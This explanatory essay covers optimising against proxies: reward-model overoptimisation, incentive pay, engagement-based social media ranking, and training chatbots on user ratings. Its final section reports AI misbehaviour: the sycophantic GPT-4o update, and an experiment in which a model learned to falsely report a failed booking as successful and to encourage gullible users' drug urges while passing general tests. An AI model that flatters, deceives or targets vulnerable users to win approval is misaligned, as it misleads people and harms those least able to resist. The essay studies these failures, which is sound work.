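These reward models therefore do not seem open to this kind of exploitation. The test cannot rule it out for others. It also measured the tail of the reward, which suggests but does not prove that the errors have a light tail too. The theorem shows only that such a bad model exists, and training may never find it. Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward would prevent the problem. The bound has to apply to each answer. With a cap of 20 per answer, the rare answers in the example could add no more than 0.0002 to the average. If the developer caps only the average, the easiest way to reach the cap may still be through a few answers with absurdly high scores.

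### How reward models behave under pressure

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first careful measurements of what happens when developers optimise too hard against a reward model. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the "gold" model, in place of humans. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's labels for 100,000 pairs of answers. They could then optimise a language model against a proxy and check every result against the gold model.

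They optimised in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks one. Reinforcement learning adjusts the language model itself, as in the usual training of an assistant. The gold score usually rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score went on rising. Gao and colleagues wrote d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model and fitted two curves to the gold score:

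- best-of-n: d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

Here α sets the initial gain and β how quickly it wears off, and both depend on the proxy. For best-of-n sampling the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 for n = 1,000. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement learning curve cannot be right very close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

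With α = 1 and β = 0.1, for example, the best-of-n curve, d(1 − 0.1d), reaches 1.6 at d = 2, peaks at 2.5 at d = 5, and falls back to 1.6 at d = 8 and zero at d = 10. A developer who stops at half the best distance still gets 75% of the possible gain, but one who goes to twice the best distance loses all of it. Both errors lose less on the reinforcement learning curve, where stopping at half the best distance keeps 85% of the possible gain and going to twice the best distance keeps 61%.

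Independent normal errors in the proxy cannot explain the fall in the gold score, since they only slow its gain. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to extremal failure. Larger proxies and more data gave better gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies did little better than chance.

Two findings by Gao and colleagues make a KL limit harder to use. Reinforcement learning needed far more divergence than best-of-n to reach a given gain, so a safe limit for one method does not carry over to the other. Adding a KL penalty to reinforcement learning had the same effect as stopping early and did not improve the gold score at a given divergence, though they warn that this may depend on their training settings.

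They also estimated the benefit of retraining the reward model on fresh judgements along the way. If α and β stay the same in every stage, splitting the training into k equal stages adds βd log k to the final score. Going from one stage to two adds as much as going from two to four, so each further round of judgements helps less.

The main limitation is that the gold model stands in for human raters, who may themselves prefer an answer that only looks right. The experiment therefore leaves out the gap between ratings and what users need. The language models were also too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately, and Gao and colleagues caution that the curves may not hold for models that can.

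Later work has confirmed the rise and fall more firmly than the exact formulas. Some newer methods train a language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that these methods overoptimise too. The reinforcement learning curve fitted the results for these methods well, but a simple parabola in d fitted about as well.

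The effect of the language model's size is less clear. Gao and colleagues tried two sizes, and the gold score peaked at almost the same divergence for both. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) compares this result with two other experiments. In one, which used direct methods, a model with 6.9 billion parameters overoptimised less than one with 1 billion. In the other, more capable agents often exploited a faulty reward more. A developer therefore cannot assume that a limit that suited one model will suit another.

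Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the safe amount of optimisation depends on the amount of data, but *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposes one. In its theory, the achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of the smaller of the KL divergence and the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Once the divergence exceeds that logarithm, increasing it further brings no more gain and risks overoptimisation. Each tenfold increase in data therefore justifies raising the KL limit by about 2.3, the natural logarithm of 10.

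They tested the data part of the rule with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of up to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The predicted curve fitted the best gold score closely, and far better than the number of comparisons or its square root did. For the smallest proxy, the plain logarithm fitted about equally well. By their formula, increasing the comparisons from 600 to 300,000 raises the achievable gain by only about 40%. The theory assumes normally distributed rewards, so it doesn't cover heavy tails, and nobody has yet tested the rule with human judges or full reinforcement learning.

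### How strongly to pay for a measure

A bonus can cause harm even when the measure contains no random error, because people change what they do in response to pay. *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, 2002) describes a performance measure by two properties. Distortion is the extent to which it rewards the wrong mix of work, and risk is the extent to which it varies for reasons outside the worker's control.

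Suppose a worker can do useful work, a, and useless work, u. The firm gains a. The measure is a + 3u, so it counts useless work three times as heavily as useful work. The firm pays a fixed salary plus a bonus of b for each point of the measure. Effort costs the worker ½a² + ½u². The worker adds to each kind of work until the next unit costs as much as it earns, which gives a = b and u = 3b.

The salary has to be high enough for the worker to accept the job, so in the end the firm bears the cost of all the effort, including the useless part. The net value is

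a − ½a² − ½u² = b − ½b² − 4.5b² = b − 5b².

The firm's gain is highest at a bonus rate of b = 0.1, where it equals 0.05. It falls to zero at b = 0.2, and at b = 1 the firm loses 4. If the measure counted only useful work, the best rate would be 1 and the firm would gain 0.5. The distortion therefore removes 90% of the possible gain even when the firm chooses the best bonus rate.

The same steps work for any number of tasks. The bonus should equal the sum of each task's value to the firm times its weight in the measure, divided by the sum of the squared weights. Here that is (1 × 1 + 0 × 3)/(1 + 9) = 0.1. The bonus should be small if the measure puts heavy weight on things the firm does not value.

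Risk lowers the best rate further, because a worker who dislikes an uncertain income wants compensation for it. In the standard model, this compensation is ½rs²b², where b is the rate, s² is the variance of the measure's random error, and r is how strongly the worker dislikes risk. The best rate becomes 1/(10 + rs²). If rs² is 10, the rate falls from 0.1 to 0.05.

Adjusting the rate can only partly make up for a badly distorted measure. If the firm finds a way to count useless work once instead of three times, the best rate rises to 0.5 and the net value to 0.25, five times the previous maximum.

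### Why limited capability can make a crude proxy safe

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* gives a counterpart to the bonus example for AI agents. It compares an agent's results with those of the best plan anyone could choose without knowing either the designer's preferences or how the world works. The paper's example of such ignorance is a robot with untrained controls, which falls over and lies there, useless but harmless. A superintelligent robot with an arbitrary objective might rearrange the world to satisfy that objective.

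The paper's catastrophe theorem concerns an agent that knows its environment and fully maximises a proxy fixed in advance. It gives the minimum information the proxy must contain about the designer's preferences. This minimum grows with the information needed to identify one safe outcome, and with the number of alternatives needed in case the agent cannot bring that outcome about. For an agent that maintains a company's software, the paper suggests that identifying a single outcome would take terabytes, and that perhaps millions or billions of alternatives would be needed.

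These figures depend on the strong assumption that the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of another. An extension lets the agent generalise within groups of similar outcomes, but not between groups. People generalise much more widely, and reward models do too, to some degree, so the real requirement may be far smaller.

The paper's "Goldilocks' Law" does not depend on this assumption. Under this law, a limited agent can gain from even a very crude proxy. Here the agent maximises λ times the expected proxy reward, minus the KL divergence from an even mix of the best uninformed plans, where λ is the optimisation pressure. The result holds if there are finitely many plans and outcomes, and some of the uninformed plans may in fact be better than others.

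When λ is tiny, the agent shifts only a little probability between plans it might have followed anyway. The expected value of the goal changes by about λ times the covariance between the proxy and the goal among those plans. Suppose there are ten harmless plans, and the designer knows only which five are slightly better on average. A proxy that favours those five produces a small improvement without moving the agent far enough to reach anything extreme.

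So a proxy that is positively correlated with the goal among the options already in use will help at first, but the theorem does not give the value of λ at which it stops helping. Limiting the agent in this way also limits how much good it can do.

### When to stop

Anyone who can measure the goal itself, even slowly and on a small sample, should do so at intervals while the optimiser runs, then keep the version that did best instead of the last one. The optimiser must not have access to these measurements, or they become part of the proxy.

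The measurements will be too noisy to find the exact peak. If judges rate 100 answers from each version of a model and the ratings have a standard deviation of 1, the difference between two versions' mean ratings has a standard error of about 0.14. On the illustrative curve, the judges would probably miss the gain of 0.1 from d = 4 to d = 5, but they would easily notice the loss of 0.9 from d = 5 to d = 8. When several versions are too close to separate, the earliest is the safest choice because it gives up little and is furthest from the decline. Picking the best of twenty versions by noisy ratings is also a best-of-n selection, so the winner needs fresh ratings before anyone relies on its score.

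Someone who selects from a fixed pool can compare how well random samples from the top 1% and the top 10% by score meet the goal. If the top 1% do no better, the stricter cutoff is a waste of effort. If they do worse, it is too strict. The overall correlation between score and goal can easily fail to show this, because the top 1% make up so little of the data.

Sometimes the designer can see the effect on the goal only after the damage is done, so they have to set a limit in advance and should err on the low side. In the pay example, half the best bonus rate still achieves 75% of the possible gain, while double the best rate achieves none. A reasonable first limit is the range of scores in the data that justified the proxy. Maier and colleagues' case for a safety margin is strongest when the harm would be irreversible, because the designer cannot find the peak by going past it.

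A limit on how hard to push a proxy applies only to the optimiser it was tested on. A firm should recheck its bonus rate if it hires people who are better at finding loopholes, and a developer should repeat the measurements after changing the training method or moving to a more capable model.

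## Choosing what a social media feed ranks by

Every time someone opens a social media app, the feed scores a large pool of posts and puts the highest scorers at the top. The platform cannot observe which posts the person will be glad to have read, so it usually scores them by expected *engagement*, meaning recorded behaviour such as clicks, watch time, replies and return visits. Its engineers still have to decide which behaviours to count and how much weight to give each.

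### From predicted actions to one score

In 2023 Twitter (now X) became the first major platform to publish its engagement formula, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* The feed first collects candidate posts. For each one, models trained on past behaviour estimate the probability that the user will like it, retweet it, reply to it and so on. The feed multiplies each probability by a fixed weight, adds up the results and ranks the posts from highest total to lowest. The weights include 0.5 for a like, 1 for a retweet, 13.5 for a reply, and 75 for a reply that the post's author then engages with, according to Social Media Today.

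Suppose the models make these predictions for two posts:

| | Wedding photo | Provocative political claim |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a like | 20% | 4% |
| Chance of a retweet | 2% | 1% |
| Chance of a reply | 1% | 3% |
| Score if a reply counts 13.5 | 0.255 | 0.435 |
| Score if a reply counts 1 | 0.13 | 0.06 |

With Twitter's weight of 13.5 on replies, the photo scores 0.5 × 0.20 + 1 × 0.02 + 13.5 × 0.01 = 0.255 and ranks below the political claim. The order changes at a weight of 4.5, so the photo ranks first if replies have a weight of 1. Both rankings use the same predictions, so more accurate predictions would not settle which post belongs at the top.

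The weights multiply predicted probabilities, not counts, so one reply does not cancel 27 likes. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* (2026), a blog post about X's more recent code, adds that rare actions need larger weights to affect the total. By its reading, a reply now has ten times the weight of a like. X released that code in January 2026 (PPC Land, *X's algorithm source code drops*, 2026). X says that a newer model makes the predictions, but the final score is still a weighted combination of them.

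### How YouTube and Facebook changed their measures

Until 2012, YouTube recommended videos largely by how many people clicked on them. Uploaders could win clicks with a misleading title or thumbnail, even if viewers left within seconds, so YouTube began ranking by watch time instead. Cristos Goodrow, an engineering executive there, wrote on the company's blog in 2021 that views immediately fell by 20%. The new ranking no longer rewarded clicks alone, but uploaders could still raise their score by padding a video or making it hard to stop watching. Goodrow acknowledged that viewers do not value all watch time equally. YouTube later began asking some viewers to rate videos from one to five stars, and it counts only time spent on videos rated four or five stars as "valued watchtime".

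Facebook announced its change in January 2018. Mark Zuckerberg said that passively watching videos seemed to be worse for people than interacting with friends, and that the feed would now favour "meaningful social interactions". He expected people to spend less time on Facebook as a result. Internal documents that the former employee Frances Haugen gave to the Wall Street Journal showed that Facebook was also responding to a decline in comments and other interactions. The newspaper reported in September 2021 that a like earned one point, an emoji reaction or plain reshare five, and a substantial comment 30. *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm?*, from the NYU Center for Social Media and Politics, reports that Jeff Allen, a former Facebook data scientist, called Twitter's published weights very similar to this formula.

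Facebook's researchers wrote in the leaked memos that misinformation, toxicity and violence were unusually common among reshared posts. European political parties told the company that they had responded to the new ranking by posting more negative content, and one Polish party estimated that its share of negative posts had risen from half to 80%. These reports cannot separate the formula's effect from everything else happening in politics, but they describe the adversarial failure one would expect once publishers know what earns points.

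A later change gives better evidence of the effect of a single weight. In 2019 Facebook's data scientists found that posts with many angry reactions were especially likely to contain misinformation or toxic material. The company cut the weight of the angry reaction to zero in September 2020. According to documents the Washington Post described in 2021, users then saw less misinformation and disturbing content, and their activity did not fall.

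### Effects on what people see

Outside researchers have compared engagement ranking with a chronological feed, which shows the newest posts first. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) audited Twitter with 806 American users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each user and the ten newest tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then rated all of them in random order.

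The tweets the algorithm selected expressed 0.47 standard deviations more anger. (Researchers often call a difference of 0.2 small and one of 0.5 medium.) They were also more partisan and more hostile to the reader's political opponents, each by 0.24. Among political tweets alone, the difference in anger was 0.75. Users had chosen whom to follow, but the ranking showed them more anger than those choices alone would have.

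*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) compared the first 100 posts in the chronological and algorithmic feeds of several hundred users in 2023. News organisations supplied 27% of posts in the chronological feed but 11% in the algorithmic one. The algorithmic feed had more posts from political activists (27%, against 22%) and entertainment accounts (52%, against 42%). It also had a larger share of conservative posts, by about three percentage points, and of liberal posts, by about one.

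Switching to a chronological feed improves some things and worsens others. During the 2020 US election, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, moved a random sample of Facebook and Instagram users to one. On Facebook, these users saw less uncivil content and more from moderate friends, but on both platforms they saw more political content and more from untrustworthy sources. According to Iyer (2023), in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, uncivil content on Facebook fell by almost half, while the share from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two thirds. By 2020, Facebook's ranking demoted posts that fact-checkers had rated false as well as maximising engagement, so switching to a chronological feed also removed this protection.

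Ranking may also narrow the range of accounts that get attention. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) modelled a chronological feed using records of who retweeted whom. Users engaged less on average, but they spread their engagement more evenly over accounts they already followed, instead of concentrating on those popular with similar users. This result comes from a simulation in which users could see only accounts they had retweeted before.

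### Effects on satisfaction

Milli and colleagues also asked users whether they wanted to see more tweets like each one. Users rated the algorithm's tweets slightly higher overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but rated its political tweets lower, by 0.18. Readers felt more of every emotion the survey covered. Anger rose most, by 0.27, and happiness rose by 0.12. In this audit, engagement was a tolerable proxy for what users said they wanted overall, but a poor one for political tweets.

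Removing hostile posts can make scrolling less unpleasant. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) describes two parallel experiments that changed the feeds of X users in the summer of 2024 without the company's help. A browser extension sent each feed to a language model, which looked for eight attitudes, such as partisan animosity and support for undemocratic practices. Posts that expressed at least four made up about a tenth of the average feed. The extension moved such posts far down the feed in one experiment and added more of them in the other.

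In short surveys inside the feed, Piccardi and colleagues found that people who saw fewer hostile posts scored 5 points lower on anger and about 4 points lower on sadness, out of 100. Adding hostile posts had roughly the opposite effect. Neither change significantly affected the emotions people reported in a survey after the experiment, so these effects were probably short-lived. Time on X, likes and reposts did not change significantly either.

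A feed designed to be socially better may still be less enjoyable. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five alternative rankings on 9,386 desktop users of Facebook, Reddit and X for up to six months around the 2024 election. In the main results, which pooled all five rankings, an index of positive experiences on the platforms fell by 0.038 standard deviations. Most of the drop came from one ranking that inserted news from credible outlets and another that inserted posts contradicting political stereotypes. The ranking that promoted constructive posts and demoted toxic ones had no significant effect on the index.

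Daily use fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 minutes on X. The rise on X came from an outsider's changes to the ranking, so X's feed may not have been the best even by the platform's own measure of use. These figures cover only desktop use, though, and most people use social media on their phones.

### Effects on political attitudes

Most of these experiments measured *affective polarization*, the gap between people's feelings towards their own party and towards the other one. Many used a "feeling thermometer" that runs from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

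| Experiment | Change to the feed | Participants | Effect on partisan feeling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues | Chronological feed for three months | About 23,000 on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram | None detected |
| Gauthier and colleagues | X's algorithm on or off for seven weeks | 4,965 | None detected |
| Piccardi and colleagues | Fewer hostile posts for one week | 727 | Other party 2.1 degrees warmer |
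| Piccardi and colleagues | More hostile posts for one week | 529 | Other party 2.5 degrees colder |
| Stray and colleagues | Five alternative rankings for up to six months | 9,386 | Gap between parties 1.5 degrees smaller |

The 2020 experiment also found no significant effect on views about issues or on political knowledge. Its sample sizes come from Princeton SPIA (2023). Iyer describes two related experiments on Facebook, one that removed reshared posts and another that cut content from like-minded sources by about a third. Neither measurably changed polarization. *Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (2026) reports that cutting exposure to untrustworthy sources by about 70% had no measurable effect on attitudes. Meta helped design the 2020 studies. The independent observer Michael Wagner judged them rigorous but said that the company's influence over the agenda had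 limited the researchers' independence.

The null results are compatible with those of Piccardi and colleagues, because a chronological feed changes many things at once and may add some divisive posts while removing others. Removing hostile posts specifically had a small but detectable effect. Participants saw 91% fewer of them, and the 95% confidence interval for the extra warmth ran from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees. Stray and colleagues had a larger sample and found an effect of similar size, 0.027 standard deviations on their full polarization index. They detected no change in support for partisan violence, empathy for the other side, wellbeing or knowledge of the news.

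Gauthier and colleagues found effects on opinions about current events. Users whom the researchers switched from X's chronological feed to its algorithmic feed became 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president positively. An index of all such opinions moved 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. Switching users from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one had no comparable effect.

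One likely reason is that the algorithm changed whom people followed. New users of the algorithmic feed followed more conservative activists, whose posts would still appear in a chronological feed. An experiment that only switches an algorithm off can therefore miss an effect the algorithm has already had. The two groups also differed from the start, because the 24% of participants who had been using the chronological feed had rejected the default. The results held after adjustment for age, education and similar traits, but people who reject a default may differ in ways the survey did not measure.

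All these experiments changed the feeds of a small share of users, so publishers had no reason to write differently. If a platform changed its ranking for everyone, publishers might adapt, as the Polish party said it did. Stray and colleagues expect such adaptation to increase the benefits of their rankings, but nobody has tested this.

### Whether people want what they click on

A platform can reply that its users know what they like, since they choose to open the app and keep scrolling. Economists call what people choose their *revealed preferences* and often trust these more than *stated preferences*, because people can say in a survey that they want more foreign news without having to read any. Some evidence supports the platforms. Users in the Twitter audit slightly preferred the algorithm's selection overall, and people whom Guess and colleagues moved to a chronological feed spent much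 less time on Facebook and Instagram. Iyer reports that they spent more time on TikTok and YouTube. Anyone who overrules these choices also risks imposing their own taste on users.

This argument assumes that the same preferences govern every choice a person makes. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan dropped that assumption in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022). In their model, a reflective "system 2" decides whether to open the app, but an impulsive "system 1" can then keep the person scrolling.

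Suppose someone gains 6 points of benefit per visit from seeing news of friends, but loses 0.2 points for each minute because they would rather spend the time elsewhere. If the feed keeps them for ten minutes, they gain 4 points overall. If a new ranking keeps them for 25 minutes with posts they do not value, they gain only 1. Engagement has risen by 150% and the benefit has fallen by 75%, but the app is still worth opening, and they would give it up only if visits lasted more than 30 minutes. Visits could also become longer because the feed shows posts they value more, so the platform cannot tell from the minutes alone whether it has helped.

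A user might try to retrain the feed by ignoring tempting posts. Shirali (2025) examines what this would take in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*. In one example, a person wants calm music while working but finds a favourite singer hard to turn off. Suppose the singer's songs keep them listening for 20 minutes on average and calm music for five. A service that maximises listening time will switch to calm music only if the person accepts the singer's songs less than a quarter of the time. Each time they refuse, they give up a little enjoyment now for better recommendations later.

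Shirali proves that this works only for users who look far enough ahead. The others adapt to the algorithm. A small signal that takes the user some effort, such as an extra click to show disinterest, can greatly reduce how far ahead users need to look. The same reasoning applies to a chatbot whose operator earns more from longer conversations. Shirali's model assumes that the algorithm responds optimally to users' strategies, so it does not show how far ahead users of a real service would need to look.

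How often engagement and considered preferences differ is a separate, empirical question. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026) reports interviews with 20 Americans aged 19 to 24 who said they wanted reliable news but engaged with unreliable sources. They mostly blamed the ranking. Kim and colleagues chose people who showed this gap, so the interviews cannot show how common it is. The Twitter audit is better evidence of that, and it suggests that the platforms' reply is roughly right for most posts but wrong for political ones.

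### What else a feed could rank by

A platform can rank by **surveys about individual posts**. It asks a sample of users whether a post was worth their time, trains a model to predict the answers, and ranks by the prediction. The answers reflect considered judgement better than clicks do. Milli and colleagues simulated this method by reordering about 20 tweets per user according to that user's own answers. The new feed was less angry and less partisan than the one Twitter's algorithm produced, but mostly because it removed tweets from the other political side and attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common. Milli and colleagues also tried breaking ties between equally wanted tweets in favour of the less hostile one, which removed much of the hostile content without this bias.

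Users answer few surveys, so the ranking depends mainly on the prediction model. That model can fail under heavy optimisation, as the reward models that Gao and colleagues tested did. Publishers could also learn to write posts that people like to be seen approving of.

**General instructions.** Settings and written requests let users express preferences that rating a single post can't capture. Kim and colleagues asked participants to design a news feed for an invented person. The participants prioritised qualities such as accuracy and diversity, and found the results more satisfying than a feed that maximised engagement. However, they did not have to use these feeds themselves, and earlier research reviewed in the paper found that people often struggle with such controls.

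Explicit signals are also open to organised campaigns wherever one user's actions affect what others see. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata, 2026) reports a survey of 100 users, 32 of whom had deliberately engaged with posts, or avoided doing so, to influence other people's feeds. Some campaigns help other users. In a simulation with data from the book site Goodreads, readers of popular books promoted ten niche titles, which improved recommendations for readers with niche tastes and reduced overall accuracy only slightly. Bots could use the same method to do harm. A platform that profits from engagement has little reason to stop either kind of campaign, since both add activity.

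**Long-term retention.** In the model by Kleinberg and his co-authors, the reflective side decides whether to come back, so return visits contain information that time spent does not. Return visits also matter to the business. But changes in retention are slow to appear and hard to detect. Stray and colleagues cite industry experience that users take about three months to adjust to a new ranking. A platform would need about 360,000 users in each group to reliably detect a rise in retention from 90% to 90.2%. Retention also misses harm that doesn't drive people away, like the 25-minute visits in the example. A platform can raise it with notifications, and some people return only because their friends are there.

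**Agreement across groups.** *Bridging* rankings favour posts that people on opposing sides value. Suppose two parties are equally large, and 90% of one and 10% of the other approve of one post, while 45% of each approve of a second. The first post has the higher average approval, 50% against 45%, but a ranking that scores each post by its approval in the less favourable party puts the second ahead, 45% against 10%. Under this ranking, a publisher gains little by pleasing one side at the other's expense.

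Ranking posts by approval across groups requires someone to decide which groups count, and a post that matters a lot to a small minority may score badly with everyone else. Accounts can also pose as members of the other side to approve their own side's posts. One ranking that Stray and colleagues tested replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both Democrats and Republicans to value. On its own, it had no statistically significant effect on polarization, and it reduced time on X. A version that promoted qualities such as compassion and reasoning and demoted insults and outrage reduced polarization by 0.042 standard deviations. Publishers could learn to imitate the wording that such classifiers score highly.

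### Rulings on engagement-driven design

Courts and regulators have mostly ruled on users' choices and particular features, not on which measure a feed should use. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to offer at least one feed not based on profiling the user. In October 2025 an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to preserve Dutch users' choice of that feed, because Facebook and Instagram kept returning them to the profiled one. In February 2026 the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's design was addictive and broke the act, citing infinite scrolling, autoplay, notifications and the recommendation system.

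American courts have disagreed about whether platforms are liable for what their algorithms recommend. Section 230, a federal law, protects platforms from most claims over users' posts. In August 2024 one federal appeals court held that TikTok's recommendations were the company's own speech, which the law did not protect. In February 2025 another held that the law protected Facebook's ranking. Plaintiffs have since concentrated on product design. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in a case brought by a young woman who said their apps had addicted her as a child.

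A California law restricts "addictive feeds" for minors unless a parent consents. In September 2025 a federal appeals court allowed most of it to take effect. The law targets feeds that use a person's data to choose posts, so it could apply to feeds ranked by surveys or retention, as it does to feeds ranked by clicks.

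## Training an AI assistant on ratings and test scores

A company that runs a chatbot can count return visits, as social media platforms do. It can also ask users to rate individual answers and, for tasks such as programming, run automatic tests on the work. Each of these measures has failed in practice. The best-documented failure of ratings came in April 2025, when OpenAI began withdrawing a ChatGPT update four days after starting to release it.

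### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, including whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. When it updated GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Researchers call this *sycophancy*, the tendency to affirm what a user believes or wants at the expense of accuracy or good judgement.

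In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI first blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. It gave a fuller account on 2 May, in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The thumbs signal and several other changes had each looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Suppose, for example, that the main signal gives a candid answer 1.0 and a flattering one 0.7, while the thumbs signal gives them 0.2 and 0.8. If training uses a weighted average of the two signals, the flattering answer scores higher once the thumbs signal has more than a third of the weight, even though the scores from each signal stay the same.

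Before release, OpenAI tested the model on fixed sets of questions, and the results generally looked good. It then ran an A/B test, giving the new model to a small number of users and comparing their behaviour with everyone else's. The users who got the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers who had spent time talking to the model said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more worried about tone and style and did not name sycophancy. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but none of the tests required for release measured it.

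OpenAI therefore had to weigh good results against a vague unease about the model. It released the model because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision. The user trial was also weaker evidence than it seemed. Its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and training had just pushed the model towards answers that earn a thumbs-up, so those ratings were likely to rise whether or not the answers had improved.

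The release finished on 25 April. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had noticed a problem, and that night it changed the standing instructions that the model receives with each conversation. The next day it began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours. It then promised to add tests for sycophancy, let volunteers try some models early, and treat behaviour problems as grounds for stopping a release, even when the evidence is only qualitative and the A/B test looks good.

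Neither account reports an experiment that removed only the thumbs signal, so it is uncertain how much that signal contributed to the sycophancy. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and said that the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations had made the sycophancy worse in some cases.

### How a small preference for agreement grows

Training on human preferences is supposed to correct a model's faults, but it often makes sycophancy worse. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, explain how. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual method of training on ratings.)

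Suppose a user states a false belief, and 55% of the time raters prefer an answer that agrees with it to one that corrects it. The standard reward model then scores the agreeing answer higher by log(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2. The best solution when training with a KL penalty is to multiply each answer's starting probability by e^(λr), then rescale the results to add up to one. In this formula, r is the reward and λ, the optimisation pressure, is 1 divided by the penalty's weight. Each unit of λ therefore multiplies the odds of agreement by 0.55/0.45, or 1.22.

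The table gives the chance that the trained model agrees with the false belief, for three starting models.

| Pressure (λ) | Agreed 1% of the time at first | Agreed 20% at first | Agreed 50% at first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2% | 23% | 55% |
| 5 | 2.7% | 41% | 73% |
| 10 | 7.0% | 65% | 88% |
| 20 | 36% | 93% | 98% |

If raters favour agreement only 55% of the time, training on their ratings can still produce a model that almost always agrees with users. A model that already gives the correct answer a high probability is partly protected, because it rarely produces the agreeing answers that training would amplify, but strong optimisation pressure weakens this protection.

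The strength of raters' preferences matters as well as their direction. Suppose a model can agree in ten ways. Raters mildly prefer nine of them to the correction, by 60% to 40%, but reject the tenth 99% of the time because it is grossly flattering. The average reward for agreeing is then slightly lower than the reward for correcting, so very light training makes agreement rarer. Once λ passes about 0.1, agreement becomes more common than it was at the start, because the model has learned to avoid the gross flattery and keep the mild kind.

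Shapira and colleagues tested how often public reward models favour answers that agree with a user's mistake. They took factual questions, added a user's mistaken belief to each, and had a model write 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it. They then scored all the answers with the reward models. For roughly 30–40% of the questions, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. When the researchers picked the highest-scoring of n answers to these questions, the chosen answer agreed with the user more often as n grew, while on the other questions it agreed less often. The average scores therefore predicted whether optimisation would increase or reduce sycophancy.

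Raters may favour agreement with a user's mistaken belief because it seems kinder, or because they share the belief. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that, if the second reason is important, sycophancy should be worse when the person who wrote the question also rates the answer. This would apply directly to thumbs ratings, which come from the user who asked.

They propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an answer endorses a false belief. In the 55% example, a penalty of 0.2 would leave the model agreeing exactly as often as it did before training. They prove that a penalty of the right size prevents any increase in agreement with false beliefs while changing the trained model as little as possible. But the penalty requires a detector that recognises agreement, including agreement conveyed only through selective emphasis, and the detector's score is another proxy that training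 can exploit.

### Users who are easily swayed

A model trained on users' approval can learn worse behaviour than flattery. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users to train a small open model that had already had safety training. In one setting, the model tried to book a ticket and the booking tool failed. Users disliked hearing about the error and could not see what the tool had done, so the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded.

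In another setting, Williams and colleagues had simulated users ask a therapy chatbot about urges such as taking drugs. Only 2% of these users were gullible and would reward the chatbot for encouraging them. The model learned to recognise these users from background details and encouraged them to act on their urges, while it still gave everyone else sensible advice. This earned more approval than treating all users alike.

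Such behaviour is hard to find with general tests. On standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language, the model trained with 2% gullible users scored the same as it had before training. Adding safety examples to the training improved the model's test scores but made little difference to how it behaved in the therapy setting. Filtering out harmful conversations worked better in some settings. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the model from lying, but the model learned to talk users out of travelling instead.

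All the users in these experiments were simulated, and nobody knows how many real people would reward a chatbot for encouraging a drug habit, but the result does not depend on such people being common. Paid raters are harder to exploit in this way because the model usually has no information about the person who will judge its answer.

### What flattery does to people

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues asked 800 people to discuss a real conflict from their lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot. Those who used the sycophantic version were afterwards about 25% more convinced that they had been in the right and about 10% less willing to apologise or make amends. They also rated its answers more highly, trusted it more and were more inclined to use it again.

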